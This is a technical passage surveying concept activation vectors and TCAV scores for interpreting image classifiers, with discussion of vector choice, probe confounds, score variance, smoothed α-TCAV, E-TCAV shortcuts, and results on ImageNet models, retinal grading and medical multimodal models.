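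The Pattern-CAV reached the maximum on all three networks. The vectors from four kinds of linear classifier, including SVMs and logistic regression, fell short of it on VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. In VGG16, for example, an SVM vector for a wing picked up so much unrelated activity elsewhere in the picture that the total sensitivity was negative. All the methods reached the maximum on ResNet18, where the sensitivity was positive across the whole picture, not just at the part, so noise was less likely to make the total negative.

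This is good evidence that the choice of vector affects the answer, though the measure is lenient. A vector that gave every image the wrong sign would score 0, which is as far from 0.5 as a score of 1.

Pahde and colleagues also compared the vectors with the change in activations that a concept causes. They made pairs of images that differed only in the concept, such as a skin photograph with and without an inserted timestamp, and subtracted one activation from the other. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the Pattern-CAV was closer to these differences than the SVM vector was, although the SVM was better at separating images with and without the concept. The comparison favours the Pattern-CAV almost by construction, since the Pattern-CAV is also a difference between activations with and without the concept. It is still the right comparison for a sensitivity test, which measures the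 effect of adding the concept.

The result does not hold for every use. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifiers for deciding whether an image contains a concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that an SVM also did better when they removed each vector's direction from the activations of image models and checked whether this harmed predictions for images that lacked the concept. In one test, a small classifier used DINOv2's activations for photographs of faces to predict whether each person was male. Removing the mean-difference vectors for attributes such as smiling changed the classifier's accuracy by an average of 15.3 percentage points, compared with 0.02 for the SVM vectors.

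Facial attributes often occur together, and the difference of averages includes whatever tends to appear with the concept. The foliage in the example above left it unaffected only because foliage was equally common in both groups. In a more controlled test, Zaigrajew and colleagues used pairs of photographs that were identical except for an added watermark. Removing the difference-of-averages vector recovered 89% of the lost accuracy for one watermark and 81% for another, while removing the SVM vector recovered 61% and 31%. The difference of averages therefore looks like the better default for sensitivity tests when the comparison images are well matched, but neither vector is safe to use when they aren't.

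### What an accurate probe may have learned

Analysts commonly judge a CAV by how accurately it classifies held-out images. Low accuracy means that the vector has not captured the concept, but high accuracy is harder to interpret, since a probe for horses can classify images accurately by detecting pasture.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this by training probes without any pictures of the concept. They first trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse" and used it to find 50 pictures without horses that it wrongly classified as horses. They then trained a second probe to separate these mistakes from other pictures without horses. On test pictures with and without the concept, average accuracy over the 148 concepts was 81% for the ordinary probes and 74% for those trained on mistakes, where guessing would give 50%.

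The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which appear in similar surroundings, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the concept. This is probably an overestimate, because they used the ordinary probe to select the second probe's training images. Pictures that score highly on a vector tend to produce a similar vector, even if the original was good.

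Their other test does not have this weakness. They replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random scenes that did not contain the concept. The accuracy of the ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, barely above chance. The artificial look of the edited pictures may explain some of the drop, but probably not all of it. The Pattern-CAV did no better, falling from 80% to 54%. It resists noise unrelated to the concept, but a background shared by most of the positive examples directly affects their average. Adding more training images improved the classifiers but not the Pattern-CAV, since a few horses on beaches hardly change an average dominated by horses on grass.

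Two changes to the fitting helped somewhat. The first used the same weight for a channel at every position in the image, which reduced the number of weights by a factor of 49 in ResNet50's last block and raised the classifiers' accuracy to 85% on ordinary images and 57% with new backgrounds. The second trained the vector on outlines of the object, so that it had to respond where the object was. With both changes, accuracy rose to 61% with new backgrounds but fell to 73% on ordinary images. The method also requires someone to outline the objects, and it tends to favour surface textures, such as a car's shiny metal, over parts that distinguish the object.

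Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to which layer to use. Probes generally become more accurate towards the end of a network, but in several late layers of ResNet50, moving activations along the "dog" vector did not raise the scores of dog breeds noticeably more than those of other classes.

### Looking at what a vector responds to

A probe's accuracy doesn't show what the probe has learned. The simplest check is to sort pictures not used in the fitting by the cosine similarity between their activations and the CAV. The ranking can give a clue about the example images. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes with a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the examples. When they sorted pictures of neckties with a vector for "model women", the top three all showed women in neckties.

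Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues sorted pictures of cars in the same way. The highest-ranked pictures for an ordinary probe showed whole street scenes with roads and buildings, while those for a vector trained on outlines tended to show shiny car parts up close. They repeat others' advice to look at pictures from the whole ranking, because the top few can be unrepresentative. They also warn of confirmation bias, since someone who set out to find a "car" vector may see the cars and overlook the road.

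Another check is activation maximisation, the technique behind the patterns that Kim and colleagues produced for knitted texture and dogs. Each step adjusts the image $x$ to increase

$$\frac{f_l(x)\cdot v}{\lVert f_l(x)\rVert}$$

Simply optimising an image to activate the vector usually produces a fine-grained pattern that means nothing to a viewer. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore rotated, resized and cropped the image at random between steps, which favours patterns that survive such changes. Their picture for "car" contained vegetation and pieces of road, but these became much less prominent after they removed the part of the vector shared with the probe trained on mistakes. Such pictures call for some caution, because other researchers have found that networks process synthetic images differently from natural ones.

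A localisation map shows which parts of a picture contribute to a probe's decision. Its value at each position is the activation multiplied by the CAV's weights and summed over the channels. For "building", Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues often found a strong response in an upper corner of the picture, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. The other two checks did not easily reveal this. None of the three checks helps much in choosing between a classifier and a difference of averages, because the pictures for the two were usually indistinguishable.

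### Concepts that need a region

All these methods assume that a concept corresponds to one direction. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out that there is no particular reason for a network's activations to be arranged this way, since the network is trained to separate classes, not concepts. Their example has two classes with stripes, tigers and zebras, and two without, lions and cows.

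Suppose tigers lie at $(1,1)$, zebras at $(-1,-1)$, lions at $(1,-1)$ and cows at $(-1,1)$. Each class occupies one corner of a square, so a straight line can separate it from the other three. But no straight line puts tigers and zebras on one side and lions and cows on the other. Both groups have an average of $(0,0)$, so the difference of averages is zero and gives no direction.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They start with a kernel $\kappa$, a function that is large for nearby activations and small for distant ones, and use it to define a concept density at any activation $a$:

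$$\rho(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\kappa(a,a_i^{+})-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\kappa(a,a_i^{-})$$

Here $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the activations of the $N$ positive and $N$ comparison images. The density is positive where concept images predominate. In the square, with one picture per class and the kernel $e^{-\lVert a-a'\rVert^2/2}$, it is about 0.37 at the tiger and zebra corners and −0.37 at the other two. This sum is slow to compute for large probe sets, so the method instead fits an SVM with the same kernel, whose boundary can be curved. The concept activation region is the part of the space on the concept side of that boundary. If the kernel depends only on distance, rotating or shifting the whole space does not change which images fall inside the region.

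A region has no single direction along which to measure a logit's rate of change, so Crabbé and van der Schaar use the TCAR score, the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region. TCAR scores agreed better than TCAV scores with human labels of which concepts belong to which classes. But a high TCAR score shows only that the concept is present, not that the model uses it. Zebra pictures can all fall inside the "striped" region even if the zebra logit would stay the same without stripes.

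It is unclear how often a concept requires a region rather than a single direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that curved boundaries described the layout of concepts substantially more accurately than flat ones. Zaigrajew and colleagues found no significant difference in the final layers of newer image models, using photographs of faces and skin lesions. On the faces, a linear SVM and two nonlinear classifiers all had an area under the ROC curve of 0.88. A single direction seems to be enough for layers like those, but this result is weak evidence about earlier layers.

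## Scoring how a class responds to a concept

Once the analyst has a direction for "striped", they measure how the zebra logit changes when an activation moves along it. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which the logit increases. This score is easy to read, but it leaves out the size of each change, which makes it unstable for concepts that have little effect.

### The rate of change along a vector

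Let $a=f_l(x)$ be an image's activation and $v$ the CAV, scaled to length 1. A step of size $\epsilon$ along the CAV changes the logit from $h_{l,k}(a)$ to $h_{l,k}(a+\epsilon v)$. Kim and colleagues define the conceptual sensitivity as the change per unit of step, for a vanishingly small step:

$$S_k(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}(a+\epsilon v)-h_{l,k}(a)}{\epsilon}=\sum_{j}\frac{\partial h_{l,k}}{\partial a_j}\,v_j=\nabla h_{l,k}(a)\cdot v$$

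By the chain rule, this dot product is the directional derivative, or rate of change, along the concept direction introduced earlier. Once the analyst has an image's gradient, each further concept at the same layer requires only another dot product.

Images of the same class can have different sensitivities because the part of the network above the layer is usually nonlinear. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the zebra logit is their product, $a_1a_2$. The gradient is $(a_2,a_1)$, so the sensitivity to a CAV of $(1,0)$ is $a_2$. An image with activations $(2,3)$ has a sensitivity of 3, and one with activations $(2,-1)$ has a sensitivity of −1. If the logit were a weighted sum such as $3a_1-a_2$, the sensitivity would be 3 for every image.

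### Counting the positive images

The TCAV score for a class with images $X_k$ is

$$\mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{\bigl|\{x\in X_k: S_k(x)>0\}\bigr|}{|X_k|}$$

If five zebra photographs have sensitivities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.02 and −0.01, four of the five are positive, so the score is 0.80. Analysts usually take a score near 1 to mean that the concept supports the class, a score near 0 to mean that it counts against the class, and a score near 0.5 to mean that it has no consistent effect.

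Kim and colleagues note that the score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, and that one could use a measure that includes its size. Five sensitivities of 0.001 would give a score of 1, higher than the 0.80 above, even though the concept barely affects the logit. A concept with a score of 0.95 is therefore not necessarily more important than one with 0.70. Schnoor and colleagues point out in *α-TCAV* that a sensitivity of exactly zero also counts as a "no". A concept that affects no image would therefore score 0, the same as one that lowers the logit for every image.

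A class's probability can fall even when its sensitivity to a concept is positive. For example, a step towards "striped" may raise the zebra logit but raise the tiger logit more, which can lower the probability of "zebra".

Averaging the sensitivities would keep their size, but each one describes only the effect of a tiny step along the CAV. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) instead take a step of fixed length along the CAV and record the change in the class's probability. They tested both measures on a classifier of lymph-node tissue, which they had trained on images with extra contrast wherever there was cancer. They then changed each test image's contrast by 3%, which is barely visible, and ranked the images by how much the prediction changed. At an early layer, ranking the images by finite-step effect gave nearly the same order (rank correlation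 0.85), while ranking them by gradient did no better than chance (−0.09). At three later layers, the gradient put 68% to 70% of image pairs in the right order, compared with 83% to 91% for the finite step. Gradients can thus be a poor guide to which images respond most, even when the change is small.

### Comparing one concept with another

A zebra classifier might respond to any bold texture, so a high score for "striped" does not show that stripes matter more than dots. Relative TCAV, which Kim and colleagues also introduced, addresses this by using competing concepts as the comparison images. To test stripes, the analyst fits a vector that separates striped images from a pool of dotted and meshed ones, then calculates the score as before. With only two concepts, swapping them reverses the vector, so their scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero.

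A high relative score can still belong to a concept that counts against the class. This is easiest to see with the difference-of-averages CAV before scaling. If $\mu_C$, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_R$ are the average activations for stripes, dots and random images, then

$$\nabla h\cdot(\mu_C-\mu_D)=\nabla h\cdot(\mu_C-\mu_R)-\nabla h\cdot(\mu_D-\mu_R)$$

The relative sensitivity is the difference between two ordinary sensitivities. If stripes change the logit at a rate of −0.1 and dots at a rate of −0.4, the relative sensitivity of stripes is 0.3. If this held for every image, stripes would get a relative score of 1 even though they lower the logit each time, so it makes sense to report the ordinary score as well.

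### Ruling out chance

Any set of images produces a CAV, including a set with nothing in common, and that CAV produces a score. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues fit the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random comparison images each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. For $R$ runs with average score $\bar{T}$ and standard deviation $s_T$, the test statistic is

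$$t=\frac{\bar{T}-0.5}{s_T/\sqrt{R}}$$

They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They test two hypotheses, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. At one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the test removed "dotted" vectors that had given high scores for zebras.

A concept can pass the test even if its effect is small. With 500 runs, an average score of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.2, $t$ is about 3.4 and the concept passes easily. The test also accounts only for variation in which random images are drawn, so it cannot detect a bias in the concept images, which are the same in every run.

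Meaningless vectors don't always score 0.5 on average, so analysts often measure their scores. *Explaining Explainability* (2024), by Nicolson and colleagues, describes the procedure. The analyst fits additional CAVs between pairs of random image sets and compares their scores with those of the concept's CAVs. The comparison uses a significance threshold of 0.01 and Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. The random CAVs' average score is often very close to 0.5, but when it differs, it is a better baseline than 0.5.

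Pfau and colleagues replaced the t-test after finding that it accepted even concepts they had chosen for being irrelevant to the class. Their permutation test shuffles the labels of the example images, fits a vector to the shuffled labels and calculates that vector's score, repeating this up to 500 times. The p-value is the share of these scores that lie at least as far from 0.5 as the concept's score. This test is stricter because it compares the concept's score with individual scores from meaningless vectors. The t-test uses the standard error of the average, which shrinks with every additional run, so a trivial difference eventually becomes significant.

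### Why more examples may not settle the score

A concept's score can change from one run to the next. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau give the example of an analyst who gets 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, which would support different conclusions. They prove that, with the concept images fixed and under mild conditions, the variance of a logistic-regression CAV falls as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. An image's sensitivity is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, so its variance falls at the same rate.

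The score behaves differently because it depends on the sign of each sensitivity. Suppose one image's sensitivity is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$. The probability that it is positive is $\Phi(\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If $\mu$ is above zero, this probability approaches 1 as $N$ grows, so the image's vote is almost always "yes" for large $N$. If $\mu$ is zero, the sensitivities get closer to zero as $N$ grows, but the probability that one is positive remains 1/2. The vote therefore keeps a variance of 1/4, the largest possible for a number between 0 and 1.

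Averaging over a class would remove this noise if the sign of each image's sensitivity to the concept varied independently, but all the images share one CAV, so their signs can flip together. If a tenth of the images are neutral and always flip as a group, each flip changes the score by 0.1, and the score's standard deviation is 0.05 regardless of the number of images in the class. Wenkmann and Garreau call such images borderline points.

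They varied $N$ from 10 to 300, fitted 50 CAVs at each value, and fitted the curve $a/N+b$ to the variance of the TCAV scores, where $b$ is the variance that would remain with unlimited random images. For striped, zigzagged and dotted textures at one layer of ResNet-50, logistic-regression CAVs gave $b = 0.0013$, a standard deviation of about 0.04. The remaining variance was much larger in a small network that predicts people's incomes, where SVM vectors for "male" and "female" left a variance of 0.05 to 0.10, or a standard deviation of 0.23 to 0.31.

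Slow convergence may explain part of this remaining variance. An image whose true sensitivity is slightly above zero looks neutral until $N$ is well above $(\sigma/\mu)^2$. If $\sigma$ is 1 and $\mu$ is 0.01, that takes well over 10,000 images. An analyst with a few hundred images would see the variance either way.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random images into $s$ batches, fitting a CAV with each batch and averaging the scores. If the variance of a single score is roughly constant, the variance of the average falls as $1/s$. They confirmed this by dividing 2,000 random images into different numbers of batches. To get a stable vector, they instead recommend fitting a single CAV with as many random images as possible.

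### Replacing the vote with a probability

Schnoor and colleagues blame the yes-or-no vote for the instability. Their α-TCAV score replaces it with a smooth function of the sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{\alpha}=\frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x\in X_k}\Phi\bigl(\alpha\,S_k(x)\bigr)$$

A large positive sensitivity still contributes almost 1 and a large negative one almost 0, but a sensitivity near zero contributes about 1/2. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how steeply the contribution rises from 0 to 1. As $\alpha$ grows, the score approaches ordinary TCAV, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, every image's contribution approaches 1/2.

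In the five-image example, suppose a new batch of random images changes the fourth sensitivity from 0.02 to −0.02. The ordinary score falls from 0.80 to 0.60, though almost nothing has happened. With $\alpha=10$, the contributions of the five images are:

| Sensitivity | Ordinary vote | $\Phi(10S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.579 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 0.460 |
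| Average | 0.80 | 0.81 |

After the change, the fourth image contributes 0.421 instead of 0.579, and the α-TCAV score moves only from about 0.81 to 0.78.

Schnoor and colleagues derive two values for $\alpha$. The first makes each contribution a probability. Before seeing any data, they treat every value of the true sensitivity $\mu$ as equally plausible. After observing a sensitivity $S$ with variance $\sigma^2/N$, they describe $\mu$ by a normal distribution centred on $S$ with that same variance. The probability that $\mu$ is positive is then $\Phi(\sqrt{N}S/\sigma)$, which gives

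$$\alpha^{\dagger}=\frac{\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}$$

The right $\alpha$ is 1 divided by the standard error of the sensitivity, so the example's $\alpha=10$ would be right if every sensitivity had a standard error of 0.1. The sensitivity of 0.02 is a fifth of that standard error, which gives a 58% probability that the concept truly raises the logit for that image.

The second value reproduces the average result of splitting the examples into $s$ batches:

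$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{N}{s-1}}=\frac{\alpha^{\dagger}}{\sqrt{s-1}}$$

With five batches, it is half of $\alpha^{\dagger}$. In the example, $\alpha$ would be 5 and the score would move from 0.79 to 0.77.

The standard error differs from image to image, so Schnoor and colleagues recommend calculating it separately for each one. For image $i$ with gradient $z_i$, it is the square root of

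$$\tau_i^2=z_i^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(v)\,z_i$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(v)$ is the covariance of the CAV. For the difference of averages, the analyst does not need the full covariance matrix, which would be enormous. It is enough to take the dot product of $z_i$ with the activation of each example image, calculate the variance of these products within the concept group and within the comparison group, divide each variance by the number of images in its group and add the two. Each image then contributes $\Phi(S_i/\tau_i)$ under the first choice and $\Phi\bigl(S_i/(\tau_i\sqrt{s-1})\bigr)$ under the second.

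Neither choice makes the variance vanish for a neutral concept. Under $\alpha^{\dagger}$, the quantity $\alpha S$ has a standard normal distribution for every $N$, so an image's contribution is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 0.9. Its variance is 1/12, a third of the ordinary vote's, and more examples do not reduce it. Keeping $\alpha$ fixed as $N$ grows would make the variance vanish, but the score would no longer be a probability.

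### One large sample or several small ones

Schnoor and colleagues also dispute the advice to split the examples. Each batch has $N/s$ images, so its CAV has $s$ times the variance of a CAV fitted to all $N$. The extra noise pushes the average vote towards 0.5 and can hide a real effect. Their formulas give the following results for one image and five batches. The "clear" concept has a true sensitivity of twice the standard error of an estimate from the full sample.

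| Method | Neutral concept: mean | Neutral concept: variance | Clear concept: mean | Clear concept: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CAV, ordinary vote | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.98 | 0.022 |
| Five CAVs, votes averaged | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.81 | 0.030 |
| One CAV, $\alpha^{\dagger}$ | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.92 | 0.017 |
| One CAV, $\alpha^{*}$ | 0.50 | 0.032 | 0.81 | 0.015 |

For the neutral concept, splitting works as Wenkmann and Garreau describe and cuts the variance by a factor of five. For the clear concept, it lowers the average from 0.98 to 0.81 and makes the result slightly more variable than an ordinary vote. The $\alpha^{*}$ score needs only one fitted vector. In both cases it has the same average as splitting and a lower variance, by about a third for the neutral concept. Schnoor and colleagues prove that its variance is never larger than that of splitting, for single images and for whole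 classes, if the CAVs are normally distributed with a known covariance. In practice the analyst has to estimate the covariance, so the proof does not strictly apply.

They tested the methods on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs with labelled attributes, using a nonlinear classifier trained on the fixed features of a pretrained ResNet-18. The test covered ten attributes, ten bird classes and three training runs. For sample sizes of 40, 160 and 400, they drew the example images 250 times and compared each method's scores with those from a more precise reference CAV. Scores varied most under ordinary TCAV and least under $\alpha^{*}$, and the average scores under $\alpha^{*}$ closely matched those from splitting. The smooth scores ranked the concepts almost exactly as their yes-or-no counterparts did, so they offer little benefit to an analyst who only wants to rank clearly different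 concepts.

The experiment also shows a limit of smoothing. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a CAV fitted to pooled photographs may partly represent the species. Schnoor and colleagues therefore built a second reference by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species, then averaging over species. The $\alpha^{\dagger}$ score did best against the pooled reference, but $\alpha^{*}$ was generally more accurate against the balanced one. Some smooth scores moved further from the balanced reference as the sample grew, because the larger sample reduced the uncertainty about a direction that was slightly wrong.

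Using all the examples for one CAV, with an error estimate for each image, therefore seems better than splitting them. However, both references in the bird experiment are CAVs, so the evidence shows only how well a score estimates the response to a vector, not whether the vector represents the attribute.

### The last layer as a shortcut

Schnoor and colleagues had a good reason to train a nonlinear classifier, since a linear one would limit the TCAV score to 0 or 1. Many image classifiers end with a linear step, in which the logit is a weighted sum of the last activation's numbers plus a constant, $w_k\cdot a+b_k$. The gradient is then $w_k$ for every image, so the sensitivity is always $w_k\cdot v$, and the score is 1 if this product is positive and 0 otherwise. Pfau and colleagues noted this in 2021, and Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) state it as a theorem in *E-TCAV* and use it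 to save time.

The effect is common in practice. In ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, the only steps after the last convolutional layer are averaging over positions and a linear step, so both are linear. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals and matched positive controls* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that every TCAV run at such layers in skin lesion classifiers gave a score of exactly 0 or 1. With the default settings of the TCAV version in Captum, a software library for explaining models, 95.8% of the scores were 0 or 1.

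A score of 1 at such a layer reflects only the sign of $w_k\cdot v$, so it is weaker evidence than it may appear. Significance tests don't help much. The t-test only checks whether the sign stays the same when the random images change. No concept can be significant under the permutation test, because every shuffled vector also scores 0 or 1, which is just as far from 0.5. Reporting $w_k\cdot v$ with its standard error would be more informative.

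Aslam and colleagues use the theorem as a shortcut in their method, E-TCAV. To estimate a concept's score at one of the last few layers, E-TCAV fits a CAV at the penultimate layer, just before the linear step, and checks the sign of $w_k\cdot v$. This requires no forward or backward passes for the class's images. If the classifier's final part is nonlinear, they use the layer after its last nonlinear function. For the CAV, they recommend the difference of averages, which they call SignalCAV.

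The shortcut assumes that earlier layers would give scores similar to the penultimate layer's. To check this, Aslam and colleagues measured the agreement between an earlier layer and the penultimate one as 1 minus the absolute difference between their scores, averaged over concepts. On photographs of faces, skin lesions and drawings of geometric shapes, agreement was mostly above 0.75 for the last four layers before the penultimate one, with exceptions such as 0.20 for faces at the nearest layer of DenseNet121. Agreement at the nearest layers of ResNet-50 and InceptionV3 was between 0.96 and 1, but this is weak evidence for the assumption. Only averaging separates those layers from the penultimate one, so with the same example images the difference of averages must give the same score at both.

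Results were worse on ImageNet, where Aslam and colleagues tested stripes against several animals. In ResNet-50, agreement was 0.66 one block further back and 0.35 three blocks further back, where the scores differed by 0.65 on average. SVM vectors agreed better, at 0.93 and 0.54, so the researchers recommend them for complex data such as ImageNet. However, SVM scores usually varied more between runs. On ResNet-50, their average standard deviation was 0.134 for ImageNet and 0.268 for skin lesions, compared with 0.047 and 0.111 for the difference of averages. The researchers attribute this to the SVM's reliance on the few images closest to the boundary, which change with each random batch.

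On photographs of faces, E-TCAV cut the running time by 13% to 32% for ResNet-50, depending on the layer, and by 16% to 29% for DenseNet121 and InceptionV3. The savings are probably limited because the analyst still has to process the example images and fit the vectors. They grow with the size of the network and the number of class images, so E-TCAV is most useful for repeated tests during training. Saving at most a third of the running time hardly justifies skipping the layer of interest in a single analysis.

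## What concept tests found in image classifiers

Kim and colleagues ran the first concept tests on GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two classifiers trained on ImageNet. They tested colours, textures, objects, gender and race as concepts in every layer of GoogLeNet and the last three layers of Inception V3. They scored each concept relative to others, for example stripes relative to dots and zigzags.

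### Expected and unexpected associations

Many of the results matched common sense. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. In GoogLeNet, stripes ranked as the most important texture for zebras with every vector that passed the significance test. These results reveal little about the classifiers, but a method that failed to produce them would be hard to trust.

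For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures of each competing concept with an image search engine and found that "arms" mattered more than the others. An earlier picture, generated to activate a unit for dumbbells, had shown an arm holding the weight, and the score quantified that association. Schmalwasser and colleagues, who developed FastCAV, later recommended at least 60 images per concept, based on how accurately their vectors separated concept images from random ones.

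The tests also found associations with gender and race, although nobody had trained the networks to recognise either. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". For "ping-pong ball", one racial category stood out from the others, consistent with an earlier qualitative finding. The scores don't measure how often the networks would misclassify an apron on a man, and the vector for "female" may partly reflect clothing or setting.

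In a smaller test, Kim and colleagues slightly altered two sets of images, one of random noise and one of ordinary pictures of other things, so that the network would classify them as zebras. It did so for nearly all of them, but their concept scores were distributed differently from those of real zebra photographs. The scores therefore depend on more than the predicted class, though Kim and colleagues don't consider this difference enough to defend against such attacks.

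### Where in the network a concept matters

Probes detected colours well at every layer and objects better in later layers. The class scores' sensitivity to concepts followed a different pattern. Stripes influenced the zebra score in GoogLeNet's earlier layers, and race influenced the ping-pong ball score more in layers closer to the output.

Later experiments partly support the idea that textures belong to the earlier layers. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a ResNet50 from scratch and fitted texture vectors at the end of each of its four blocks after every pass through the training data. The vectors were more likely to be accurate in the early and middle blocks. In a ranking of textures by how early and how well the network learned them, "wave" came first in the first block, second in the second and 32nd in the last, but "lined" stayed near the top throughout.

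The researchers also repeated a test of the class "ladybug" on GoogLeNet. Polka dots mattered most in the earlier layers, but stripes also mattered in the later ones. They suspect that stripes mattered because many ladybug photographs contain blades of grass.

Neither measure identifies a single layer where the network "has" a concept. As Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found, a probe's accuracy may partly reflect a concept's usual surroundings. *Explaining Explainability* also compared scores across layers. In ResNet-50, probes for stripes were over 96% accurate at every layer tested, yet the TCAV scores for stripes were inconsistent, and some earlier layers suggested no sensitivity. To measure this more generally, *Explaining Explainability* defines a consistency score:

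$$\left|2\left(q-\tfrac12\right)\right|$$

Here $q$ is the share of layers at which the concept's score exceeds that of random vectors. The result is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. Across six ImageNet classes and 16 concepts, the average was 0.868, so about 93% of layers agreed on the direction of the effect. This is reassuring for most concepts, but an analyst who tests only one layer could still pick one that disagrees with the majority.

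### Captions as a known shortcut

Nobody knows exactly what GoogLeNet should depend on, so Kim and colleagues also trained networks for which they could estimate the right answer. They used pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom. In the cleanest version of the training set, the word always named the class. In the others, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced it with probability $p$.

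The researchers trained four networks, each with a different value of $p$, then tested them on pictures without captions. If a network's accuracy stayed high, it must have been able to use the picture, and if it fell, the network had relied on the caption. These results gave an approximate ground truth for the TCAV scores. For the image concept, the researchers fitted a vector to each class's pictures. For the caption concept, they kept the caption and randomly shuffled all the other pixels.

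For cabs, accuracy on caption-free pictures indicated that all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the image concept scored higher than the caption concept in each. For cucumbers, accuracy on caption-free pictures and the score for the image concept both rose across the networks as captions became less reliable.

The caption experiment is the strongest evidence in the 2018 paper because it compares the scores with the network's behaviour. Aslam and colleagues instead rely on a known correlation in their training data, which consists of photographs of faces. About 99% of the blond people in the dataset wear no necktie, so they expect neckties to count against the class "blond". This is a weaker test because a network may not have learned that shortcut. The caption experiment has limits too, since a network that can classify a picture without its caption may still use the caption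 when there is one. The published comparison covers only cabs and cucumbers, and it is easier to separate a caption from a cucumber than stripes from a zebra.

### What people concluded from saliency maps

Kim and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps would have given people the right answer, using the same networks trained with 0% and 100% caption noise. They recruited 50 online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, they saw four pictures with their maps, rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network on ten-point scales, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

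Participants identified the more important concept from the maps 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With about 300 judgements, a gap of two percentage points could easily be chance. In more than half of the conditions, participants either saw no significant difference or rated the wrong concept as more important. For the cab network with perfectly reliable captions, they thought the caption mattered more, although the network relied mainly on the picture. Participants were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

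The study is good evidence that these maps misled people, but it doesn't show that people would understand a concept score any better, because participants never saw a TCAV score. A taller bar for "image" than for "caption" does answer the question more directly, but the researchers had chosen those two concepts in advance because they knew what the networks could use.

### Grading eye disease

The 2018 paper also tested a model that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable condition that can cause blindness. Grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors assign them by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and laser scars from earlier treatment.

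For grade 4, the signs that doctors associate with that grade had high TCAV scores, and an unrelated sign had a low one. For grade 1, the model partly diverged from the doctors' criteria. Microaneurysms scored highly, as expected, but so did a sign labelled HMA that is more typical of grade 2. This may explain a known error, which is that the model often graded mild cases as grade 2. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance for grade 1. The researchers did not retrain the model to do so, so the explanation remains untested.

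### Medical shortcuts in multimodal models

Large multimodal models take text and images as input and answer in text, so they have no fixed "malignant" logit to test. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) instead use the log-probability of a chosen answer, divided by the answer's length in tokens. They also replace hand-picked concepts with a list of up to 20,000 words. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, rates how well each word fits each image. For each word, they fit a linear regression that predicts these ratings from the multimodal model's activations, and use its weights, scaled to length 1, as the CAV.

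Visual concept ranking averages the sensitivities over all images, so unlike the TCAV score it keeps their magnitude. It repeats the analysis on resampled images and applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of words. With 20,000 words, a concept needs a p-value below 0.0000025 to count as significant.

To check the method, Janizek and colleagues fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B, a small open model, on simple drawings with eight pairs of features, such as red or green and square or circle. They varied how strongly each feature predicted the label. They measured each feature's true effect by comparing the model's answers for test drawings with and without the feature. Across 800 measurements, the concept scores and the true effects had a correlation of 0.53. The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the pairs, but the method failed for left versus right and top versus bottom.

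This test was somewhat generous. For two pairs, the expected words were not significant, so the researchers picked from the top-ranked words instead, using "loops" for empty shapes and "bars" for stripes. An analyst who didn't already know the answer would find it harder to pick the right words.

A second test used a feature that made the label less likely in the training images but more likely in the test images. The concept score had the correct sign in 92% of 60 runs. A simpler method, which correlates OpenCLIP's ratings with the model's predictions and doesn't use the model's activations, had the correct sign in only 18%. The simpler method had done slightly better than the concept score when the training and test images were alike, so the activations matter most when an auditor's images differ from the training data.

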